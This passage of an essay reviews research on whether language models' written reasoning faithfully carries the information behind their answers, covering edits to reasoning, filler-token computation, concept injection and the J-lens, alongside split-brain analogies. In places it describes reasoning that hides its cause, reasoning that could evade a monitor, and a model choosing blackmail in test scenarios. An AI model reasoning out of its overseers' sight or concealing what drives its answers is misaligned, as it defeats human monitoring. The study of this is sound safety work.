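*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Most of this research comes from AI safety, where people hope to monitor models by reading their reasoning. They call the reasoning "faithful" if it accurately represents the process behind the answer, so they want information to take the path through the text. In a joint-access test, the path through the text is the confound because it acts as a relay. The same experiments are useful for studying both faithfulness and this confound.

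### Four ways to change the text

Suppose a model has to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, and writes "Tesla died at 86. Element 86 is radon." An experimenter can change this in four ways:

- Cut the reasoning short, by stopping the model after "Tesla died at" and requiring an answer.
- Insert an error, by changing 86 to 79, the atomic number of gold.
- Paraphrase the reasoning, for example as "Tesla was 86 at his death."
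- Replace the reasoning with filler text, such as a row of dots.

Inserting an error into the written reasoning can give the clearest result. If the model now answers "gold", the altered number reached the answer through the text. If it still answers "radon", it may have gotten the age from somewhere else, or it may have noticed the error. If it names any other element, we can conclude only that the change disrupted something.

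The model has a way to detect the edit. The software computes new activations from the altered number onwards but keeps the cached activations for the earlier words. Those may already contain 86, because the model was about to write it. Later passes can then draw on both the altered number and the earlier activations that conflict with it.

| Change to the text | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
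|---|---|---|
| Cutting it short | The answer did not need the missing text | The missing text supplied a fact, or room for more computation |
| Inserting an error | The fact took another route, or the model corrected the error | The text relayed the altered value, if the answer matches it |
| Paraphrasing it | The meaning was enough | The wording mattered, through its style or a hidden code |
| Replacing it with filler | The answer did not need a written message | The message mattered, or the model could not use the filler |

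### The first systematic tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied all four operations to a 175-billion-parameter model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where they cut or altered the text.

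| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
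| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the school science questions, the model usually gave the same answer no matter how little of its written reasoning remained. On algebra, its answers depended heavily on that reasoning. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point, so a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

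Errors changed more answers than cuts did on every set of questions. After a cut, the model can still use whatever other information it has, whereas a false statement competes with that information. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern in newer models, which often copied a wrong final value into the answer. This shows that the model reads its own text, but not that it needed the text to bring two facts together.

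Altering an intermediate value is a better test. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that the model used the altered value in later steps and ignored the steps that had produced the original. Removing the words around the values did not hurt performance. This is what we would expect if the written values relay information between steps, but the model was small and trained on artificial tasks, and it may have had no other way to pass the information on.

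Multiple-choice questions make the effect of an altered value harder to trace. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those own at least four, and the model has to give the overall percentage with at least four. The correct answer is 7.2 per cent. When 24 was changed to 20 in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2 was closer. If the model had been free to write any number, an answer of 6 would have left little doubt that it had used the altered value.

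Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy. The model that reworded it had not seen the question, so it could not add a better argument. The benefit of the reasoning evidently did not depend on a code hidden in its wording.

The researchers also compared how often written reasoning changed the answers of models of different sizes. It did so more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight sets. On addition problems, written reasoning had less effect on the answer in larger models and on easier sums. A relay found in one model may therefore be absent in a larger one given the same question.

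### Models trained to reason

Developers now train models with reinforcement learning to write much longer reasoning, in which the models often check and revise their work. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped this reasoning at different points in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and forced an answer each time. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, even the earliest forced answers often matched the final one. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers began near chance and improved gradually.

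The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal states. On MMLU, the probe could predict the answer long before another model could from the text alone, while the models being probed were still writing as if undecided. On the science questions, the probe and the model reading the text improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but their rates differed more for GPT-OSS. Size had the same effect that Lanham and colleagues had found. The probe could predict most MMLU answers early on in the largest version of DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy started near chance in a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

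If the answer is settled before the reasoning begins, it did not depend on information relayed through the text. Gradual improvement as the reasoning gets longer is harder to interpret, because more text also gives the model more computation.

Inserted errors now have much less effect. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine open models with wrong steps, false facts, unrelated text and random characters. The models nearly always recovered. The strongest still answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly after as many as five wrong steps. This may be partly because the study used only problems that every model had already solved, and because some of the inserted facts were plainly false.

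These answers may still have depended on the text, because the models often wrote "Wait" after the error and then worked out the correct step. If a model reads "Tesla died at 79" and writes "Wait, he was 86", its answer may depend on the written 86 as much as it would have depended on the 79. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the remaining reasoning 9 to 32 per cent longer, as one would expect if the models were correcting the error in writing. To test whether the correct value was available by a route other than the text, an experimenter has to demand the answer immediately after the error.

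Paraphrasing did no harm in 2023, but now it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. von Recum and colleagues attribute this to a loss of caution. About 15 per cent of sentences in the original reasoning expressed doubt, but when the models continued after a paraphrase, the rate was about half that, and they often stopped much sooner. Paraphrasing would also reduce accuracy if the original wording contained a hidden code. The evidence for a loss of caution is modest. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase increased by three percentage points the share of problems that a model usually got right.

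A model may also ignore an edit because it would not have written such a sentence itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other reasoning, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate its next sentence repeatedly and kept versions that expressed the idea they wanted.

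Generating the sentence again also helps detect a relay. Two continuations from the same point share all their cached activations up to the first word that differs, and random sampling determines that word in each. If one continuation contains 86, the other contains 87, and the answers differ accordingly, the difference must have come through the text. The method works only when the model gives both numbers enough probability for sampling to produce each.

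### Filler text as extra computation

A model cannot use filler supplied by an experimenter to pass information to itself. Any improvement from that filler must therefore come from extra computation, as with Opus 4's improvement on two-fact questions.

Lanham and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest original reasoning, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Extra computation alone therefore did not explain the benefit of written reasoning in their model, though the model may never have learned to use dots.

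*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use meaningless dots in place of written reasoning. A model with 34 million parameters was trained on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which it has to decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 05, 75 and 30 qualify, because both columns add up to 10. With twelve strings, the model was right 66 per cent of the time without dots, which is close to guessing, and 100 per cent of the time with them. The model can use each dot to process a different pair of strings, and a later layer can check whether a third string completes the set.

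The model learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that divided the puzzle into independent pairs. Training on dots alone did not help, and solutions in which each step depended on the previous one almost never helped. Dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they cannot carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones, as a written number can. They let the model do more computation in parallel without allowing a longer chain of steps.

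Large models now benefit from filler text without special training. On 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent right when it answered immediately and 51 per cent right when a count from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots, meaningless Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, which suggests that the model wasn't just reacting to a prompt that seemed to expect careful answers. Smaller gains appeared as early as Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024.

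In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the filler positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the task was to recall one number and add a given number to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54 to 72 per cent. When the task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21 to 24 per cent, and Kimi's from 27 to 36.

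The researchers translated the internal states at the dots into the words or numbers they most resembled. In the task with two recalled numbers, DeepSeek's states resembled the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so a model can evidently hold two contents at once and still fail to combine them.

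They then took pairs of questions that differed only in the recalled fact, and copied the cached activations at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of likely answers. The model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time, so the dots influenced the result but did not fully determine it. In the task with two recalled numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 per cent of the effect of copying all of them.

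Models can also produce the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, did so in 71 per cent of attempts when the researchers asked it not to reason in words. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 29 to 39 per cent when it wrote 25 dots, and to 46 per cent when it counted to 25. The model read back its own output, but that output held no information about the problem. This resembles a patient tapping a steady rhythm on the table while a surviving nerve bundle carries the message.

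If a model performs better with written reasoning, that is weak evidence that it relays information to itself through the text, unless filler of similar length helps less. Even then, the text may help by feeding intermediate results back to the model or by prompting it to approach the problem better.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, they count its reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) found such omissions in at least 80 per cent of cases across three small models. The precise figure is doubtful, because the model used to detect mentions missed about two-thirds of them. Earlier work summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026)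 suggests that models trained to reason mention hints more often, but it tested only one kind of hint.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, compares these omissions with the explanations that split-brain patients invent. When an experimenter shows the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient gets up and walks. His speaking left hemisphere never received the word, but he readily explains that he wanted to get a drink. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the left-hemisphere interpreter.

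In both cases, a fluent explanation leaves out the cause. But the patient explains an action he has already begun, so his explanation cannot have caused it, whereas a model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. The patient's speaking hemisphere also had no access to the word "walk", while the hint is in the model's prompt, where every later pass can use it.

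The patient's explanation also involves a form of cross-cuing. His speaking hemisphere sees and feels his body walking, so it learns what the right hemisphere decided to do, but not why, and it builds the explanation around that. An explanation can therefore depend on a relay without mentioning what started the relay.

Written reasoning can pass on the effect of a hint in the same way. A model that has read the professor's opinion might dwell on the arguments for B and pass over a problem with it. Zaman and Srivastava measured this by mixing prompts and reasoning. Let *p*(prompt, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

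direct effect = *p*(with hint, original reasoning) − *p*(without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − *p*(without hint, original reasoning)

If the probability of the hinted answer is 10 per cent with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced, 30 per cent with only the hint and 40 per cent with only the reasoning, the hint's direct effect is 20 points and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 30. The professor's hint had an indirect effect above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. The pattern did not always hold in Qwen-3-32B, a model trained to reason. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting data, the reasoning written under it made the hinted answer less likely.

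Some of the indirect effect may come from reasoning that ends by stating the hinted answer, which the model then copies. To see how the effect built up, Macar and colleagues took 40 pieces of reasoning in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They gave fresh copies of the model each question without the hint, along with growing portions of the reasoning. The copies chose the hinted answer more often as they received more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, so the bias was not only in the conclusion. In the original runs, the model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had a hint, which suggests that the hint made it less likely to question its own steps.

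Omission could also mean that the reasoning is incomplete, mentioning only some of what influenced the model. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 explanations for each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one in a smaller set would mention the professor. The chance rose with the size of the set and was nearly 90 per cent for sets of 16 in one model. They took the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but a model that mentioned the professor in only 13 per cent of its explanations would reach the same figure by chance. The small models almost never mentioned other hints, however many explanations they produced.

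In a joint-access test, searching the written reasoning for the two contents would miss some cases where the text relays a content without stating it. A model could write that Tesla died "fourteen years short of a century", and a later pass could work out 86 from that, even though the number isn't in the text.

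## Contents a model holds or reports without having written them

A content that never appears in a model's text, even in disguise, cannot have travelled through the text. Experimenters who use such contents therefore don't need to search the model's written reasoning for relays. They can plant a content in the model's internal states, or find one already there and change it. Researchers at Anthropic have done both. Most of their experiments involve one content at a time, so they are not joint-access tests, but they show what an internal route can carry when the content is absent from the text.

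### Reporting a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes planting concepts in Claude models to test whether they can report on their own internal states. For a concept such as lightning, an experimenter asks the model about lightning, records its internal state just before it answers, and subtracts the average state for many other concepts. This leaves a list of numbers more or less specific to lightning. The experimenter then adds this list to the model's internal states while it processes a different prompt, tells the model that someone may have planted a thought, and asks whether it notices one.

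Transformer's news article *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the planted concept on about 20 per cent of trials, and that less capable models did much worse. The significance of this result depends on the false-alarm rate, or how often a model claims to notice a planted concept when there is none. A model that said "yes" on 20 per cent of trials whether or not a concept had been planted would be detecting nothing. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models and found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across a range of prompts, so a "yes" from those models reliably meant that the experimenters had planted a concept.

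Trials without an injection cannot rule out every kind of false "yes", because an injection might disturb a model so much that it would agree to almost anything. Naming the right concept is better evidence, since a blind guess among thousands of concepts would hardly ever be correct.

Lindsey also required that the report not depend on the model reading its own earlier output. A strong injection can make a model write about the injected concept regardless of the topic. If a model injected with "ocean" writes two sentences about waves and then reports that it is thinking about the sea, it may have read this from those sentences, as a patient's speaking hemisphere can read a drawing. The report would be accurate, but it would not be evidence that the model has access to its internal state.

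Detection at the very start of an answer meets this requirement, because the text the model has seen by then is identical whether or not the experimenter has injected a concept. If the model reports an injected thought only on injection trials, the difference must come from its internal states. Lindsey therefore found it more interesting that the model noticed an injection at all than that it could name the concept.

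A model usually names an injected concept later in its answer, after it has written other words that it can read back. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models could often tell that something was wrong without reliably identifying what it was, and sometimes invented a concept. The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept. Detection alone conveys one bit, like the head shake in Gazzaniga's light test, but a joint-access test needs the content itself. A model that first writes "something bright and sudden" and then "lightning" may have relayed the content to itself before naming it.

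Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, largely closed this gap by writing the start of the answer for the model, including the claim to have detected a thought, and leaving the model to fill in only the name of the concept. With nothing planted, the model's most likely choice was "elephant". When the researchers planted "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it filled in "lightning", and it named other planted concepts correctly on most trials. The planted word did not appear earlier in the answer, so the model could not have read it back from the text.

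They then disabled part of the inner route by switching off some of the heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. They chose the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that were best at copying this kind of content to later positions. Correct reports fell from 54 per cent of trials to 9 per cent, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce them. In ordinary text, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

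This is about as close as anyone has come to a callosotomy on a language model. The cut removed most of the model's ability to report the content but left its ordinary use of language nearly intact, so the reports depended on specific connections between positions.

The planted pattern generally makes the model more likely to say the word in question. Adding it just before a gap that calls for a noun might produce the right noun without the model being aware of its own state. That is a serious objection to calling the result introspection, but it matters less here because the content still got from the question to the answer without anyone writing it down.

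### Reading the words a model is ready to say

The pattern for "lightning" in that experiment belongs to what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, the set of internal representations that are poised to be put into words. They find these representations by measuring how small changes inside the model affect what it might say:

1. Take the model's internal state at one layer and one position in a text, and calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would alter the final layer, at that position and at later ones.
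2. Repeat this for many positions in 1,000 pieces of text, and average the results.
3. Combine the average with the model's own rule for turning its final internal state into words. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, along which a change makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later.
4. Score any new internal state against all of these directions, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

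In symbols, the average for layer ℓ is

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over texts and over positions *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t*

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the internal state at layer ℓ and position *t*. A table of derivatives like this is called a Jacobian, hence the "J" and the name of the technique, the Jacobian lens or J-lens.

An internal state can make a word likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts picks out directions that make the model ready to produce the word in general, even if it is about to produce something else. An internal state belongs to the J-space if it can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states and has recognisable content only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way up the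 stack to shortly before the top.

The technique can list only single tokens, so a longer word may show up as a fragment, such as "black" for "blackmail", and a content with no short name may not show up at all. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a content is absent.

### Silent work behind a copied sentence

Repeating an unrelated word would have made it hard for D.D.C. to name a shape silently between the two stimuli. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a comparable task, telling it to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the J-lens partway through "crookedly", and in several layers the top word was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the reading switched to the next piece of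 "crookedly".

If the model copies the sentence exactly, its output is the same whether it is concentrating on oranges or on arithmetic, so a later pass that reads the output gets no information about which it was. In a related experiment with 40 concepts, the model copied the sentence perfectly on every trial, and the concept still appeared among the top five words somewhere in nearly all of them. Because a model's output is a complete record of its outward behaviour, experimenters can be surer that it contained no cue than they ever could be with a patient, who may be moving a muscle that nobody is watching.

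The result is weaker evidence about whether the model was concentrating on purpose. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. "Orange" may have appeared only because it is associated with "citrus". "Nine" and "seven" are stronger evidence, because neither number is in the prompt and they appeared in the order needed for the calculation.

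The copying task also never requires the model to use what it is holding. Asking for the answer to 3² − 2 afterwards would not show that the model had used a held answer, since it could recalculate from the prompt, which is still available. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose global workspace theory inspired the study, proposed a test of whether a content persists across a gap. Lindsey's version uses word lists in which the first word determines the last, so a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

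A calculation that the model must answer immediately gives clearer evidence that it combines two contents. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In successive layers, 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, then 42, then 49. The number 21 depends on both 4 and 17, and the model had not written 21 or 42. In a separate test, replacing internal states at different depths showed that the calculation depended on the same layers.

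### Swapping a middle term that the model never writes

Finding a word in the J-space does not prove that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests the word might be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Experimenters can test this by changing the word and checking whether the answer changes, much as they do with a number in a model's written reasoning.

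Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal to give the correct continuation, "8". "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped how far the internal state pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

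An ant has six legs, so the new middle term had reached the answer, and no text could have relayed it. Across 50 two-fact questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps of the middle term, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the stack than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". The model therefore seems to have used the animal before it had computed the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped the numbers, both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

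The researchers also tested whether the J-space had a special role or whether any internal trace of the spider would work as well. They built a second pattern for each middle term without the J-lens, by averaging the model's internal states over various prompts that implied the term. They split this pattern into the part inside the J-space, which made up 10 to 15 per cent of it, and the part outside, and swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

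| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the second pattern inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the middle term's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the row above it. Information outside the J-space could influence the answer, but mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. When the researchers prevented those changes, the effect nearly vanished. Content therefore passes from one format to another inside the model, but this is not a relay, because nothing leaves the model.

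A model can also use a single middle term to answer several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Such swaps succeeded on 42 of 48 trials with countries, but on none of 48 with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that the J-lens does not capture. In either case, the sequence of 21, 42 and 49 may show the results of a calculation without showing the states that carried it out.

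### When the inner route fails and the page remains

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active directions at each position across a range of layers. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost no two-fact questions right, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

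The same treatment harmed the model's work on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The researchers explain this by proposing that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. One would expect the same pattern from a split-brain patient who cannot combine two contents internally but can do so on paper. This suggests that a relay through text can make up for a damaged internal route, so success with written reasoning is weak evidence about the state of that route.

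The comparison somewhat favours the written route, because the researchers deliberately spared any word that the intact model was likely to write next, including the words the model needed for its reasoning. Some of the recovery may also come from extra computation, which a run with filler text could measure.

### A set of contents or a single stream

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, collects outside assessments of the study. In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. But they doubt that the evidence yet shows more than a collection of such representations, which might share no machinery and might each reach the rest of the model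 in their own way.

In their illustration, some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence on each other. The J-lens would find both kinds, because it looks for anything that affects future words. A model built this way might report a number or a planned rhyme on request without having any process that could use the two together. Bayne and Chalmers identified this gap between access to each of two contents and access to both at once. Two words may therefore appear on the same J-lens list without having anything else to do with each other.

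Butlin and colleagues call the stronger possibility a "stream", in which shared mechanisms control what gets in and what effects it has. They see some signs of one in the J-space, which holds a limited amount and whose earlier contents shape later ones in multi-step problems. Certain attention heads also specialise in carrying its contents. But the researchers scored those heads on averages, so each head might carry only some of the contents, or carry them imperfectly. The capacity limit is also uncertain, because the J-lens may miss some accessible contents.

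The swap from France to China shows one content reaching several processes. Joint access requires several contents to reach one process, and the study offers much less evidence of that.

A list of words also doesn't show how the contents are related. If a J-lens reading contained "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", it would look the same whether the model had represented a red circle and a blue square or the reverse. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A model could hold all four words and still fail a question about which color goes with which shape, and a researcher could not predict that failure from the reading.

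### A partial replication on another model

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat parts of the study. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and calculated the J-lens from 25 pieces of text instead of 1,000. According to Anthropic's tests, this should reduce accuracy only slightly.

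| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a silently chosen item before the model names it | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a content in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Swapping the middle term of a two-fact question | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The third result is the biggest problem for using these swaps in a joint-access test. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" may be close to the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping France for China would then partly swap Paris for Beijing, so a changed answer would not show that the model had used the country to look up the capital.

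Even on that account, the model would add "French" to "capital city" within a single pass, so two contents would still contribute to one answer without a relay, though there would be no intermediate step. In Anthropic's models, the two kinds of swap differ in depth, which counts against this explanation, and Nanda considers it unlikely there.

He was nevertheless convinced that models have some kind of internal working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He attributes the failures with rhymes and arithmetic to possible mistakes by his team or to a less capable model. That is reasonable, but those failures and the weak two-fact result concern the experiments in which a model has to work something out internally. The replication therefore supports the claim that models hold unwritten contents more than the claim that they combine such contents in the J-space. The good evidence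 for the second claim still comes from Claude models.

### Two silent contents at once

Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while silently concentrating on two things, either citrus fruits and farm animals or citrus fruits and 3² − 2. At positions where one of the two categories appeared in the top ten words, the other did too 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent expected if neither affected the other. Fruit and the arithmetic answer shared a position only 9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 29 per cent. In the paper's example, fruit words appeared in one part of the sentence and the answer in another.

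The arithmetic answer came near the top of the list somewhere in the copied sentence on 95 per cent of trials when arithmetic was the only task, but on 72 per cent when the model also had to think about another concept. A model asked to hold two calculations might therefore fail because one had crowded out the other, even if it could have combined the results.

Neither version required the model to use the two contents together. Fruit and farm animals appeared in the same reading because two separate instructions put them there, as with J.W.'s bow and arrow. A task that needed both contents, such as adding the results of two silent calculations, would test joint access. Swapping one result during the copying, and then the other, would show whether both contributed to the sum. If the sum changed to match each swap while the copied sentence stayed exactly the same, one process would have used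 both results, and the text could not have brought them together. Without the swaps, a correct sum could come from redoing both calculations from the prompt rather than from the results the model had been holding.

If the contents appeared at different positions in the sentence, as the fruit and the arithmetic did, a later pass would have to gather them from the cached activations. Each would then be available separately until the model needed them together. The experiment could show when the model combined them, which the answer alone does not reveal.

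Dehaene and Naccache raise the opposite possibility, a model partitioned into two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. If the partition blocked attention between the two halves and each half received one of the contents, a correct conjunctive report would need either a leak in the partition or a relay through the text. Researchers could check the partition directly, whereas with L.B. they can't be sure that the surgery cut every fibre.

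## Whether a loop through outputs can itself count as joint access

Several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that a relay through outputs only imitates joint access, as experimenters assume when they hide a patient's hands or forbid a model to write out its reasoning. A nerve signal that crosses the corpus callosum and a spoken word that returns through the ear can both bring information to a part of the system that lacked it. If they serve the same function, it may seem arbitrary to count only the nerve signal as joint access.

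Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks when the contents came together. In the example where one part taps out its 4 for the part holding the 7, the second part can add, multiply or compare the digits once it has counted the taps. One process then has both contents and can use them freely, which is all that joint access requires. No process had both before the taps, so the answer "11" is good evidence of joint access after the taps but no evidence of it before them.

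| Case | Could one process use both contents before the output? | Can one process use both afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| One part taps and the other counts and adds | No | Yes, the part that heard the taps |
| Two hemispheres draw a bow and an arrow, and neither looks at the other's drawing | No | No |
| A model that can combine two facts immediately writes the first one down anyway | Yes | Yes |
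| A model can combine two facts only by writing the first one down | No | Yes |

The models in the last two rows could write the same text and give the same answer. Cross-cuing is a confound if we want to know what the system could do before it produced any output, for example to study the effects of surgery or the limits of a single pass. It is not a confound if we want to know what a patient can manage at home, or what a model can do when it can write before answering.

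Even after a cue, a process has access only to what the cue delivered. *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness* (Downey, 2017) describes a case from the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen in which a picture of a tree appeared on the left of L.B., a split-brain patient. His hands formed a triangle, and he said "teepee". If his speaking hemisphere had been looking at a lake, it would then have had joint access to a lake and a teepee, but not to the tree.

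### Hurley's loops through the body

The philosopher Susan Hurley made the best-known case for counting such loops as part of the mind. Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, asked how communication between two centres of consciousness differs from activity within one. She developed her answer in her 1998 book *Consciousness in Action*. As Downey sets it out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People born without a corpus callosum pass almost all the tests that split-brain patients fail, so a unified mind does not require a callosum.
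2. These people probably rely on other nerve connections. But one can imagine someone who has relied since infancy on movements of the head and body to get information from one hemisphere to the other.
3. In that person, the movements do what the callosum does in other people.
4. If the callosum helps to unify a mind because of what it does, there is no good reason to deny that the movements help to unify this one.

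Hurley claimed only that the laws of nature allow such a person, not that one exists. She also did not think every loop would count. Making the imagined person stare at a fixed point might be like a temporary operation that split one mind in two. Doing the same to a patient soon after surgery might only block messages between two already separate minds.

On Hurley's account, whether a loop counts as joint access depends on whether the person uses it deliberately or automatically. Downey points out that she assumed this without arguing for it. He argues that once cuing becomes automatic, the contents of both hemispheres guide thought, action and speech together. But practised dancers can respond to each other automatically without becoming one person, and someone who deliberately checks a shopping list is still one person. Automatic use may make a loop faster and more dependable, but it does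 not show that any one process has both contents.

Downey also argues that some patients have already reached this stage. He compares a patient who cued himself clumsily four months after surgery with another who did it well after eight years. This is weak evidence that practice changed anything, because the two were different people and Downey relies partly on the second man's low verbal IQ to infer that his cuing was automatic.

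Applying Hurley's argument to cross-cuing raises a further problem. One of her main examples, taken from the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne, is that a small change in orientation can show the same scene to both hemispheres. When a patient turns her head in this way, each hemisphere sees the object for itself, without having to read an output from the other. Movements like this could produce most of the coordination that split-brain patients show in daily life. The argument is more convincing for these movements than for taps, frowns and drawings, where one hemisphere has to interpret a sign that the other has made.

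Hurley had a more general reason for taking loops seriously. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Consciousness in Action*, she rejected the picture of the mind as a system that takes in perceptions and sends out actions. In her view, perception and action both depend on feedback from outputs to inputs. In the 1994 lecture, she gave the example of a person with paralysed eye muscles. When the person tries to glance to the right, the world seems to jump that way, although the light on the eye has not changed. This is good evidence that what someone perceives depends partly on what they are trying to do. But because the eye never moved, the feedback must have stayed inside the nervous system, so the example does not support loops that go outside it.

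### Dennett on talking to oneself

Daniel Dennett suggested in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that people may have begun talking to themselves because it linked parts of the brain that had no direct connection. He imagined early humans who already asked each other for help and answered when asked:

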